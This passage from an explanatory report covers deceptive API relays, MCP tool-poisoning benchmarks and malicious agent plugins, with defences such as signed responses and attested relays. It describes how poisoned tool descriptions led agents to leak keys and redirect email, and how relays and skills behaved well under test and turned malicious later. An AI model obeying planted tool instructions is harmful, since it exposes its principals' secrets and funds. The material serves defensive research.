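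One cheap relay that was flagged answered 41% of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official service. Another flagged relay scored 93.6% on the GPT-6 Astra questions, compared with 99.2%. A third, which charged the official price, lost its flag when the researchers stopped counting refusals as mistakes. None of these gaps proves that the relay used a different model, because added instructions or changed settings can also lower a score.

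Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the original 36 combinations of relay and model. Nine were flagged both times and 19 neither time, while five lost their flag and two gained one. Some changes were small movements around the cut-off, but others were larger. One relay that charged the official price had matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round and scored about 25 percentage points below it in the second. Some of its wrong answers said that recent events had not yet happened, as one would expect if some requests were reaching an older model. The researchers did not retest the official service against itself in the same way, so nobody knows how many flags would have changed even if every relay had stayed the same.

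Two other checks found problems that a test of answers would miss. In the first round, four relays returned tool calls that the request had forbidden. The official services never did this. All 30 calls were to a harmless placeholder, 24 came from one relay, and none appeared in the second round. They may have been a technical fault, but an agent that ran every call it received would have exceeded its instructions.

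Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. The official count for one question was 36, but three relays each reported about 4,400. The relays may have added long hidden instructions to each request or reported false numbers. Six of the 20 relays let customers look up their balance, and all six charged the listed price for the usage they reported. One of these six was also among the five that reported extra tokens, so its customers were paying for those tokens, and they could not have detected this by checking only the price per token.

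### Why one study found malicious code and the other did not

Wu and colleagues also sent coding and software-installation requests, screened 3,332 of the responses for malicious additions, and confirmed none. If the responses were independent, the true rate would probably be below 0.09%. But responses from the same relay are not independent, because an honest operator produces a long series of clean ones. The number of relays therefore matters more than the number of responses. If 9 in 428 relays inserted malicious code, a random sample of 20 relays would include none of them about two-thirds of the time.

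The studies also drew on different markets. Wu and colleagues required an English interface, payment by credit card or PayPal, and a deposit of no more than $15. These rules excluded most kinds of sellers tested in the April study. None of the 20 relays came from a list of free ones.

The tests differed as well. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes the two relays that hid their behaviour in the April study. One made no changes during the first 50 requests, and the other targeted sessions in which the agent was running commands without human approval. Wu and colleagues planned up to 185 requests for each relay and model, which could have been enough to get past the first relay's wait. But their requests were separate questions, sent without a working agent or any commands being run, so they might never have triggered the second relay. They also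 planted no credentials, so they could not have detected the most common offence in the April study.

### Identifying a model from its answers

Black-box tests use only a relay's public service. They all compare the relay's answers with a reference, but they differ in which features they compare.

The simplest test compares scores on a set of questions, as Wu and colleagues did. A poor choice of questions can make a cheap model look like an expensive one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested one apparent substitute, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 42.9% on a set of difficult science questions, close to the 44.6% of GPT-4o-mini, the model it seemed to be replacing. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that scores alone cannot expose a hidden or partial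 substitution.

A fingerprint test identifies a model by habits in its answers, whether or not the answers are right. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used one to check eight models at each of three resellers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers resembled a different model from the one on sale. In a controlled trial, the test wrongly flagged 3% of honest services. At that rate, it would average fewer than one false alarm in 24 checks, so chance is unlikely to explain 11 failures. But in four of the 11, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered. Substituting such a model would be a strange way to cheat, which suggests that some failures came from careless routing or errors in the test.

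A matching fingerprint does not guarantee good answers. Gemini-2.5-flash passed the identity check at all three resellers but answered only about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly through them, compared with 83.8% through Google. The study could not establish why.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, use a test that has no right answers. Language models are bad at producing random numbers, and each is bad in its own way. The test has four steps:

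1. The auditor asks the official model and some likely substitutes for many short random strings.
2. A program learns from these to score how untypical of the official model a given string is.
3. The auditor fixes a cut-off and works out how many requests the test will need.
4. The auditor sends that many requests to the relay and counts the strings that exceed the cut-off.

This makes it possible to calculate how hard partial substitution is to find. Let ε be the share of requests that the relay sends to a substitute, and q the chance that the substitute produces an untypical string. If the official model almost never produces one, the chance of seeing none in m requests is

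(1 − εq)^m

An auditor who wants a 95% chance of catching the relay needs about 3/(εq) requests, where ε is the fraction of requests the relay replaces and q is the fraction of the substitute's strings that are untypical. If half of those strings are untypical, the auditor needs about 60 requests when the relay replaces one in ten, and about 120 when it replaces one in twenty.

Tests on commercial models followed this pattern. The method needed roughly 64 requests to detect 5% replacement, 32 for 10%, 16 for 20% and 8 for 40%. At these request counts, it typically ranked a cheating relay as more suspicious than an honest one 95% of the time. In a stricter version with a fixed cut-off and 80 requests, it caught 85% of relays that replaced 30% of requests and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest ones. These results exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of models because the two models were too alike or the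 official model had no distinctive tendencies. For very similar models, halving the share of replaced requests roughly quadruples the number of requests needed instead of doubling it.

Wu and colleagues found the same weakness in their own question test when they mixed official answers with answers from known substitutes. The table shows how often the test raised a flag.

| Official model | Substitute | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | All replaced |
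|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

A relay that sent a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra requests to the cheaper GPT-6 Luna would almost always have passed. These figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the questions using the same substitutes' answers. A compressed copy of the same model can be even harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues trained programs to distinguish the text of four models from that of compressed versions, and the programs did no better than guessing.

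All these methods need trustworthy answers from the real model. A customer who uses a relay because the provider does not serve their country may have no way to get them. These reference answers also go out of date when the provider updates the model, so the auditor has to collect new ones from the provider for each test.

### Relays that behave well only when tested

Passing a test is evidence that a relay is honest only if dishonest relays are less likely to pass. If an agent starts with odds of 19 to 1 that a relay is honest, and all honest relays but only half of dishonest ones would pass the test, a pass raises the odds to 38 to 1. If dishonest relays can recognise the test and behave well during it, the odds stay at 19 to 1 however many tests the agent runs.

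The two conditional relays in the April study show that this happens in practice. A trial of ten requests would have provided no evidence against the relay that waited for 50 requests. The other relay targeted unattended agents, so an owner who watched every step of the trial would have removed the condition that triggered the attack. Liu and colleagues could have missed other relays whose conditions their trials never met.

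Model substitution can be equally selective. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises well-known test questions and sends those to the real model and everything else to a cheap one. The provider might also substitute less often when a customer's requests begin to look like an audit. Fingerprint tests can also be fooled. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) proves that a weaker model cannot perfectly imitate a stronger one on every possible test, but finds that it can be trained to pass the limited tests that real customers can afford.

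An agent can make its tests harder to recognise by running them from its usual account, mixing them with ordinary work, and using private questions that it changes regularly. Hidden tests work better against substitution than against theft. A relay saves money only on the requests it diverts, so it has to divert a large share of them to profit much, and random checks will eventually find some. Theft is harder to catch because it may take only one request. If a relay altered one request in a thousand at random, 100 hidden checks would have less than a 10% chance of catching it. If it altered only requests from agents with access to something valuable, checks without such access would never catch it.

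Comparing answers also fails against a relay that copies data and changes nothing, because its answers come from the official service. Planted credentials are the only test in these studies that detects copying, and only when the thief uses the copied credentials. An agent's owner can plant a decoy key too, but even if nobody uses it for a month, a thief may have kept the prompts and ignored the key.

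### What each remedy needs, and from whom

Tests give only limited assurance, so researchers have proposed ways to restrict what a dishonest relay can do. The proposals differ mainly in whose cooperation they require.

| Remedy | Agent's owner | Relay operator | Model provider | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on tool calls | Lists permitted sites and software | Nothing | Nothing | Attackers who plan around the list; copying; substitution |
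| Local log | Stores requests and responses | Nothing | Nothing | Everything, until someone investigates |
| Signed responses | Runs a program that checks signatures | Passes the signatures on | Signs tool calls and publishes a key | Copying, unless the contents are also encrypted; false bills |
| Attested relay | Checks the relay's program before sending anything | Runs published code on protected hardware | Nothing | Hardware flaws; false bills |

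The agent's owner can install a gate without anyone's help. The one that Liu and colleagues tested blocked commands that fetched files from unlisted websites or installed unlisted software. It stopped all 1,000 malicious tool calls in a constructed test and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones. But Crosley reports that in a further test, an attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time. Another program, which looked for unusual tool calls, caught 89% of the plainer attacks and about half of the subtler ones, with false alarms on 6.7% of harmless calls. Fu and colleagues found that lists of permitted actions and review by a second language model reduced the danger for coding agents but didn't remove it.

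The agent's own software can refuse any call to a tool that it has disabled, whatever the relay returns. This simpler rule would have blocked the forbidden tool calls that Wu and colleagues received. The owner's only protection against copying is to keep valuable keys out of anything the agent sends to the model. Logs don't prevent attacks, but after a theft they help the owner work out which keys the relay saw and therefore which ones need replacing.

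A gate can judge whether a tool call looks dangerous, but it can't tell whether the call came from the model unless the provider signs it. In the design by Luo and colleagues, the provider signs the parts of each response that determine what the agent will do, along with a record of the request they answer. A small program beside the agent checks the signature before the agent acts. The relay can still rearrange the formatting, as many do for ordinary reasons, but if it changes the action, the signature no longer matches. The program must get the provider's key by a route the relay doesn't control, and it must treat a missing signature as a failure, or the relay could simply remove the signature.

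This program rejected every altered response in the researchers' tests and no honest ones, and it added about 0.02% to the response time. The signature does not cover ordinary text or token counts, so it would not settle a billing dispute. It also does not stop the relay from reading the traffic. An optional second layer encrypts the contents and leaves readable only what the relay needs for forwarding, such as the model's name, but this also requires the provider to take part.

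The main obstacle is that providers have to act first, and Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls. Providers also have little reason to protect the customers of resellers that their terms prohibit. They have more reason to protect users of established routing services, which many of their own customers use.

The attested relay built by Xie and colleagues works without the provider's cooperation. The part of the relay that handles requests runs inside protected hardware. Before sending anything, the agent's software uses hardware attestation to check which program is running there. That program can only pass messages unchanged between the customer and a fixed list of providers. The relay's operator still handles accounts and billing, but sees only details such as the length, timing and token count of each exchange. The program that has to be trusted is 851 lines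 long, short enough for a customer to have audited, and the relay adds about six milliseconds to each request.

The customer must still trust the hardware, whose protections researchers have broken when they had physical access to the machine. Xie and colleagues ran their relay on a cloud platform, where the operator would not normally have that access. The design also assumes that the operator holds its own accounts with the providers. A reseller that buys access from another relay could not use the design in this form, because the next relay would have to decrypt the traffic.

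Within those limits, attestation is much better evidence than a passed test, because a relay can behave well during a test and badly afterwards. An operator cannot copy customers' keys while running a program that keeps them out of the operator's reach. The agent can also repeat the check each time it connects, so a relay that has switched to a different program would fail before it received any data.

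## What happens when an agent believes a malicious tool's description?

An attested relay delivers a model's tool calls unchanged, but this doesn't help if someone has persuaded the model to make a harmful call. A tool's provider has a good opportunity to do that. Agents find many outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Under MCP, the provider writes the description from which the agent learns what the tool does, so the provider supplies much of the evidence the agent uses to judge it.

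### How an agent learns about a tool

Suppose the company's agent wants to compare bridge fees, and a stranger offers a tool for this. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the exchange has four steps:

1. The client, which is the part of the agent's software that handles tools, asks the stranger's server which tools it offers.
2. The server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of parameters for each tool. Parameters are the blanks the agent fills in, such as the amount and the two blockchains, and each can have its own description.
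3. The client adds this text to what the language model reads, usually without checking it.
4. The model chooses a tool and fills in the parameters. The client sends the call to the server and passes the answer back to the model.

A malicious tool's description reaches the model through the same channel as instructions from the model's principal. So did the A2A agent card that contained instructions for other agents to recommend its service. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote in 2025 that language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens".

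A server can also attach annotations, which are labels declaring, for example, that a tool only reads data or may delete something. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but leaves open how a client should decide which servers to trust. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post by the standard's maintainers reports that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. The specification also recommends that a person be able to refuse tool calls, but an agent's developer can ignore this.

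### Boasts and instructions

A malicious description can mislead an agent in two ways. It can make a false claim about quality, for example that the fee tool is the most accurate available, or it can contain an instruction to do something the principal never asked for, such as sending the tool a private file. The second method is called tool poisoning, a term that also covers instructions placed in a tool's parameters or output.

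A false claim in the description raises the agent's estimate of the tool's quality or honesty. The agent may then choose the wrong tool and lose whatever it entrusts to that tool. An instruction embedded in the description can cause harm without changing the agent's estimate, because the agent may treat the instruction as part of its job. The principal can then lose anything the agent can access, even if the agent never calls the tool.

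*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models against both methods, and GPT-5 responded to them very differently. In one test, a malicious tool had a boastful description and requested a detail it didn't need. GPT-5 chose it over an honest equivalent and supplied the detail in 86% of cases. The leak was small, since the detail was only the name of the language model, but the boast had not deterred GPT-5. When a tool with a boastful description instead returned commands disguised as the user's, GPT-5 never obeyed them. But it obeyed commands placed in tool descriptions in 49% of cases, so its resistance depended on where the command appeared.

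### How wording sways the choice between honest tools

A claim of quality in a tool's description can change an agent's choice even when the tools are identical. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of identical tools and added a sentence to the description of one. They ran each pair in both orders because models also favour whichever tool comes first. The table shows how many times as often each model correctly used the tool with the added sentence as the one without it.

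| What the added sentence contained | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A claim to be the most effective tool for the purpose | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| A request to be used whenever possible | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Both | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| A claim of active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| A claim that Google developed it | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| A claim of more than 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |

None of these sentences should have had much effect, since a dishonest provider can write them as easily as an honest one. List order had an equally arbitrary effect. When the two descriptions were the same, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80% of cases and the second in 14%.

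Real services differ in more than one sentence, and models have preferences among them too. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled ten groups of five services that did the same job, such as forecasting the weather. They gave seven models 100 requests for each group and rotated the list so that every service came first once per request. If a model chose service i with probability P(i), its bias among K services was

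½ × the sum over all i of |P(i) − 1/K|

Bias here is the share of choices that would have to move to make the distribution even. For example, if a model chose one of five services 55% of the time, another 15% and the other three 10% each, its bias would be 0.35. The seven models' average bias ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. For list position, the same measure ranged from 0.17 to 0.50.

The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a service's description matched the wording of the request, though no set of features fully explained the choices. Most of the models favoured the same services, so a second model's agreement would be weak evidence that the agent had picked the right tool.

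Blankenstein and colleagues recommend first narrowing the list to tools that can do the job and then choosing among them at random. This removes the reward for boasting, because one dishonest tool among five suitable ones gets a fifth of the requests however well its provider describes it. But an agent that picked again every day would still pick the dishonest tool after five days on average. Random choice is a fair way to divide work among tools the agent has already found trustworthy, but it doesn't help the agent identify which tools are trustworthy.

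### From a demonstration to a benchmark

The security company Invariant Labs coined the term "tool poisoning" in April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes a test on Cursor, a coding assistant, using a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Instructions in the tool's description led the assistant to read the user's private keys and pass them to the tool as an extra parameter. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its approval window showed only a summary that left out the keys.

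In a second test, the assistant was connected to a trusted email tool as well as the malicious one. The malicious tool's description made the assistant use the email tool to send every message to the attacker, whatever address the user had given. The assistant did not have to call the malicious tool for this to happen.

The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a similar demonstration, in which a malicious server's descriptions caused an agent to expose messages held by a trusted WhatsApp server. The danger of connecting a new tool therefore depends on what else the agent can access. The bridge-fee tool is much more dangerous to an agent that also holds the company's wallet keys than to one that can only read public prices.

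*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measures how often such attacks work. It uses 1,348 test cases built on 45 real MCP servers with 353 genuine tools. Each case places one poisoned description among a server's genuine tools and gives the model an ordinary request. An attack succeeds if the model calls a genuine tool in the way the attacker wanted.

Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini, the most vulnerable. Every model explicitly refused less than 3% of the time. The most successful attacks kept the requested action but changed one detail, as in the email test. The benchmark recorded the calls models tried to make but did not run them, so its results don't measure how many would have caused real harm.

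Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack. For instance, turning on the reasoning mode of Alibaba's Qwen3 models raised the attack success rate by about 28 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their benchmark. Both groups attribute this to stronger models being better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Later results show that the pattern doesn't always hold.

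### Twelve frameworks and eighteen models

Most agent owners connect a language model to tools through a framework, a software package that handles the connection and could in principle block poisoned descriptions. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested whether any frameworks do this. They ran 18 models through 11 frameworks and through a plain connection to OpenAI's interface, which they counted as a twelfth.

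In each run, the agent received a harmless task and had access to two servers. One offered five ordinary tools for handling files and web requests, and the other offered tools with poisoned descriptions, parameters or replies. A folder the agent could read contained a made-up secret. A separate server stood in for the attacker's website and recorded everything sent to it. The 45 attack scenarios made 9,720 combinations of framework, model and scenario.

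The researchers excluded 505 combinations that ended in errors or that the software did not support. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the remaining 9,215, or 22.9%. The table groups these successes by the strongest evidence of harm.

| Strongest evidence | Runs | Share of successes | Share of all scored runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent made a call that served the attacker | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
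| The attacker's website received a request without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The attacker's website received the secret | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

Verified thefts were 12.1% of the successful attacks but only 2.8% of all scored runs. The true rate of theft may be higher, because in 1,067 of the runs in the first row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server. That server recorded the call but was not built to pass anything on to the website. A real attacker running the server would already have had whatever the call contained.

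The model made a much larger difference than the framework. The table shows nine of the 18 models.

| Model | Successful attacks | Scored runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
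| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer Claude models were far more resistant than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as its predecessor. Greater ability therefore doesn't consistently make a model more or less resistant. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much effort each company puts into safety training, though they did not test this.

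Nine of the twelve set-ups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, including the plain connection with no framework. The researchers read the code and found no framework that checked tool descriptions for instructions. The other three set-ups differed for accidental reasons. AG2's rate was 4.6% because its design rarely let the agent complete the final transmission. Pydantic AI's was 16.6% because it rejects tools with duplicate names, which ruled out 14 scenarios. Smolagents' was 34.4%, apparently because it presents tools to the model as program code.

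These averages hide larger differences for individual models. The success rate varied by 36.5 percentage points among the nine similar set-ups for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and by about 10 for the typical model. An owner who has already chosen a model should therefore test it in the framework they plan to use. A second full run gave similar results, with the same verdict in 93.5% of combinations and a change of only 0.1 points in the overall rate.

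### Recognising an attack and acting on it

Claude Sonnet 5 fell for only ten attacks, but in four of them it first identified the text as a prompt injection (a general term for planted instructions) and then made the attacker's call anyway. Four runs in 527 are too few to say how common this is, but they show that an agent can recognize a malicious description and still follow it. A test that only asks a model whether a description looks malicious may therefore overstate how safe the agent is. As a simple precaution, an agent's software could pause whenever the model says it suspects an attack, instead of relying on the model to act on that suspicion.

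Claude Opus 4.8 usually acted on its suspicions. It explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted 453 attacks but explicitly refused in only 17 of them. In the others, it may have recognised the attack and silently ignored it, or carried on with its task without noticing. Failing to notice is less reassuring, because the same model might follow a malicious instruction that it did notice.

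Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *When the Manual Lies* that DeepSeek and Claude models sometimes noticed, after obeying an attack, that they had done something the user did not want, and tried to undo it without being asked. An agent may be able to restore a deleted file if a copy exists, but it cannot reverse a blockchain payment or take back a secret that has already reached an attacker.

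### Why the success rates differ so much

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, MCP-TDP, produced much higher attack success rates than the cross-framework study. The researchers ran each of its 32 cases five times on each of eight models in an isolated computer. They counted an attack as successful only if it left a trace, such as a new file or an entry in a server's log. Success rates ranged from 72% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. The agents also completed the user's own task more than 90% of the time, so a user who checked only the result would seldom have noticed anything wrong.

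The benchmark appeared in May 2026, but the models it tested, which include Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier. Their age explains only part of the gap. Three of the studies tested DeepSeek-R1, and attacks on it succeeded 90% of the time in MCP-TDP, 71% in MCPTox and 3.6% in the cross-framework study. The three studies used different attacks, software and definitions of success.

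The lowest figure may also reflect poor tool use. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model completed its task without an attack. A model that often fails to use tools will also fail to carry out an attacker's instructions, so it would look safe in their results. This explanation doesn't fit Claude Opus 4.8, whose 223 explicit refusals show that it had read the instructions and rejected them.

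The best results may also make the newest models look safer than they are, because the 45 scenarios build on published attacks and those models' training data may have included similar ones. Even if the rates held for new attacks, an agent would face them repeatedly. A model that falls for 1.5% of poisoned descriptions would have about a 78% chance of falling for at least one of 100, if its mistakes were independent. The studies are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often an agent will be robbed.

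In MCP-TDP, attacks from newly added tools succeeded 82.8% of the time, while attacks from altered versions of familiar types of tools, such as file readers, succeeded 95.2% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents trust familiar tools more, as people do. But the instructions in the two groups also differed, so familiarity may not be the cause.

### Can software screen the descriptions?

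Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that reads each description when the agent first connects to a server. It looks for encoded text, unusual length and phrases that resemble instructions. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers, or 7.2%. Six of those nine mentioned another tool for a legitimate reason, such as recommending it for a different kind of file.

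In most of the scenarios that passed the scanner, the instruction was either outside the description or worded in a way the scanner's rules did not cover. Suppose these scenarios are typical of malicious tools, and the agent starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the bridge-fee tool is honest. A harmless description passes the scanner 92.8% of the time and a malicious scenario 55.6%, so a pass raises the odds to about 32 to 1. A flag lowers them to about 3 to 1. The scanner is more useful for finding tools that need a closer look than for clearing the rest.

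False alarms would also add up on servers with many tools. If each harmless description had an independent 7.2% chance of being flagged, about half of honest servers with ten tools would have at least one flag. An agent that rejected any server with a flagged tool would therefore reject many honest providers.

Filters based on language models have not done much better. Liu and colleagues tried one built on Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content. It reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 99.7% to 84.4%, but the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98.0% to 99.8%. They suggest that the filter fails because the attacker presents the harmful action as a normal requirement of the tool.

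Zhang and colleagues tested a different filter, which another team had trained on examples of risky tool use. Across their ten models, it cut the average attack success rate from 40% to 29%, but also cut the average task completion rate from 57% to 49%. The tradeoff was poor for GPT-5, where successful attacks fell by only 4 percentage points and completed tasks fell by 14.

The MCP maintainers recommend that anyone who needs a guarantee use controls that do not depend on the model's judgement, such as blocking network access. They also repeat Willison's warning about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. An agent that lacks any one of these cannot be tricked into sending private data to an attacker. For the bridge-fee tool, the owner could run the comparison in a separate session with no access to keys or private files, and pass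 only the resulting fees to the agent that pays.

### Who should do the checking?

Before publishing, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of tool poisoning and related weaknesses to four organisations. The organisations rejected all five, mostly on the grounds that someone else was responsible for addressing the weaknesses.

| Recipient | Reason for rejecting the report |
|---|---|
| LangChain (two reports) | The library is meant to pass on information exactly as it receives it, and its handling of tool inputs works as intended |
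| Developers of MCP's software kit | The application that runs the agent should review tool calls |
| Microsoft, for its AutoGen framework | The attacker must already control a server, and AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted |
| deepset, for its Haystack framework | Users should vet outside servers as they would any other service |

Each answer has some merit. A library that only passes text along has little information about what the user wants, and the scanner's results suggest that simple checks would miss many attacks. Companies are also expected to vet plenty of other software before installing it. But the answers from Microsoft and deepset depend on somebody having vetted the server, and nobody has if an agent finds the tool itself in the middle of a task.

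Microsoft's security guidance from June 2026 describes an agent that handles a finance team's invoices and uses an outside tool to check bank details. A poisoned tool description leads the agent to send a summary of unpaid invoices along with a routine query. Each step is within the agent's permissions, so by default there may be no alert. Microsoft advises companies to review a tool's description as carefully as the agent's standing instructions, and to allow only approved publishers and tools.

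Like the reply about AutoGen, this leaves the checking to the organisation that deploys the agent. The NSA notes that, according to MCP's documentation, the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles. The agency recommends that organisations choose maintained servers, audit their code and run them locally where possible. If an agent's owner has done this, the agent can restrict itself to the approved servers. The owner still has to decide which publishers to approve, and to repeat the review when a server changes its descriptions.

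## What do reviews, scans and download counts say about a plugin?

Owners deciding which publishers to approve often start with a marketplace, where others have supposedly checked each plugin. A plugin is an add-on that gives an agent new abilities. It may contain code, settings for an MCP server, or skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads when needed. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and two other companies published a shared plugin format on 6 August 2026.

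A plugin can put the user at great risk. In guidance on plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Red Hat (2026) warns that nothing runs in a sandbox and that every component inherits all of the user's permissions. A skill can also start a script that contacts an outside server, although the user agreed only to install the plugin. The agent may do little to stop an attack. Vaughan describes a study of 2,826 malicious skill files in which attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Google's Gemini CLI and 72 to 74% on Qwen Code.

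### How a plugin reaches an agent

Authors usually keep a plugin in a repository (a folder of files with a recorded history) on a site such as GitHub, and they can change the files at any time. Some marketplaces are directories of these repositories. For example, skills.sh, owned by the cloud company Vercel, lists skills with an install command and the results of three security scans. Other marketplaces are themselves repositories, and their maintainers read each plugin an author submits and decide whether to add it. A user can also point the agent directly at a repository or a link, and then nobody else checks the plugin first.

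Someone choosing a plugin may see its download count, GitHub stars and publisher, whether scanners passed it, and whether the marketplace has fixed it to one reviewed version. Public cases from 2026 tested each of these signals. Most of the organisations that reported these cases, including AIR, Zenity, ESET and Snyk, sell security products and so benefit if customers are worried.

### Borrowed stars and a clean review

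In June 2026, AIR tested several signals with a harmless skill it had made (The Hacker News, 2026). The skill offered to build marketing web pages with a Google design tool. AIR submitted it to a marketplace repository that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so it appeared under a star count the repository had earned from other people's work. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those used by skills.sh, all rated it safe.

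The skill's files contained nothing harmful. They directed the agent to an outside web page, which AIR controlled, for instructions on setting up the design tool. At first, the link led to the tool's genuine documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a criminal's script could have done anything the agent had permission to do.

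AIR counted the addresses and said it had reached about 26,000 agents. No outsider has confirmed this number, and AIR used the same report to promote a skill marketplace it was about to launch. There is better evidence for the method. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the submission and the maintainers' review on GitHub and found the file still available there on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report.

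Hoppe also notes that an honest author could have written a nearly identical skill, because it is sensible to send an agent to the latest documentation for a new tool. Only the address was wrong, because it did not belong to Google. A reviewer or agent that did not know the real address had no reason to reject the skill.

Stars can also be fake or stolen. On 26 November, AIR reported a campaign it calls TrojanPony, in which someone had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills since July. The copies worked like the originals but also installed a password stealer on Windows computers. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 stars between them, and the researchers suspected that someone had inflated the number. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan*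 (2026) reports that the attacker also used a stolen access token to put the malware into 20 repositories belonging to a real developer. One had 3,300 stars, which presumably reflected honest opinions of the code before the attack.

Written opinions are no harder to fake, as the Sybil reviewers of registered agents showed. Check Point Research describes a campaign to spread ordinary malware in which the attacker's projects had inflated stars, ratings and downloads. Some of the files also had favourable votes and "safe" comments on VirusTotal, a service that security staff use to check suspicious files. An agent that looked there for a second opinion could have found feedback planted by the attacker.

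### What a pass from a scanner is worth

The TrojanPony skills already contained malware when they were scanned, so their results show whether scanners can recognise existing malware in a plugin. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that one of the fakes was still listed on skills.sh on 29 November, three days after AIR's report, with passes from all three of the site's scanners.

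In June, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that it could get malicious skills past the scanners then used by skills.sh, usually in less than an hour. It also got past Cisco's scanner and the one used by ClawHub, another marketplace. An attacker can test a skill against a public scanner, keep changing it until it passes, and only then publish it.

If half of attackers prepare in this way and always pass, a pass can at most double the odds that a skill is honest. If those attackers have prepared for all three scanners, passing all three is no stronger evidence of honesty than passing one.

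Some attackers also target human readers. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes instructions that a reviewer is likely to miss. It is part of a series for which VirusTotal analysed 35,878 submitted skills.

### Downloads that came before the malware

A high download count is weak evidence that a plugin is safe, even if many people have used it and apparently kept it, because the plugin can change after they download it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports an August 2026 investigation by Zenity Labs, which found that attackers had copied existing skills on skills.sh and given the copies names that were easy to mistake for the originals. The copies did nothing malicious at first. Once they had a good number of downloads, the attackers added instructions that told agents to gather passwords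 and access keys and send them out.

One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity could not say how many people the attack had harmed, and the install count can't be used as the number of victims because one person can install a skill many times. The count is also little help to a new user judging the skill, because people who installed it before the change were using a harmless version. The attackers built up a good record and then exploited it, like the seller who is honest on small deals and cheats on a large one.

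Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills after Zenity reported them, but anyone who had already installed a malicious copy still had to delete it by hand. Zenity also found hundreds of empty packages whose names someone had reserved, apparently for future attacks.

A plugin's downloads may not be real. Koi, a security company, found malicious add-ons for the code editor VS Code with 2.7 million downloads, many of them fake. An agent that sees a high download count therefore has to ask whether it came from real users and, if so, which version they were using.

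### A familiar publisher

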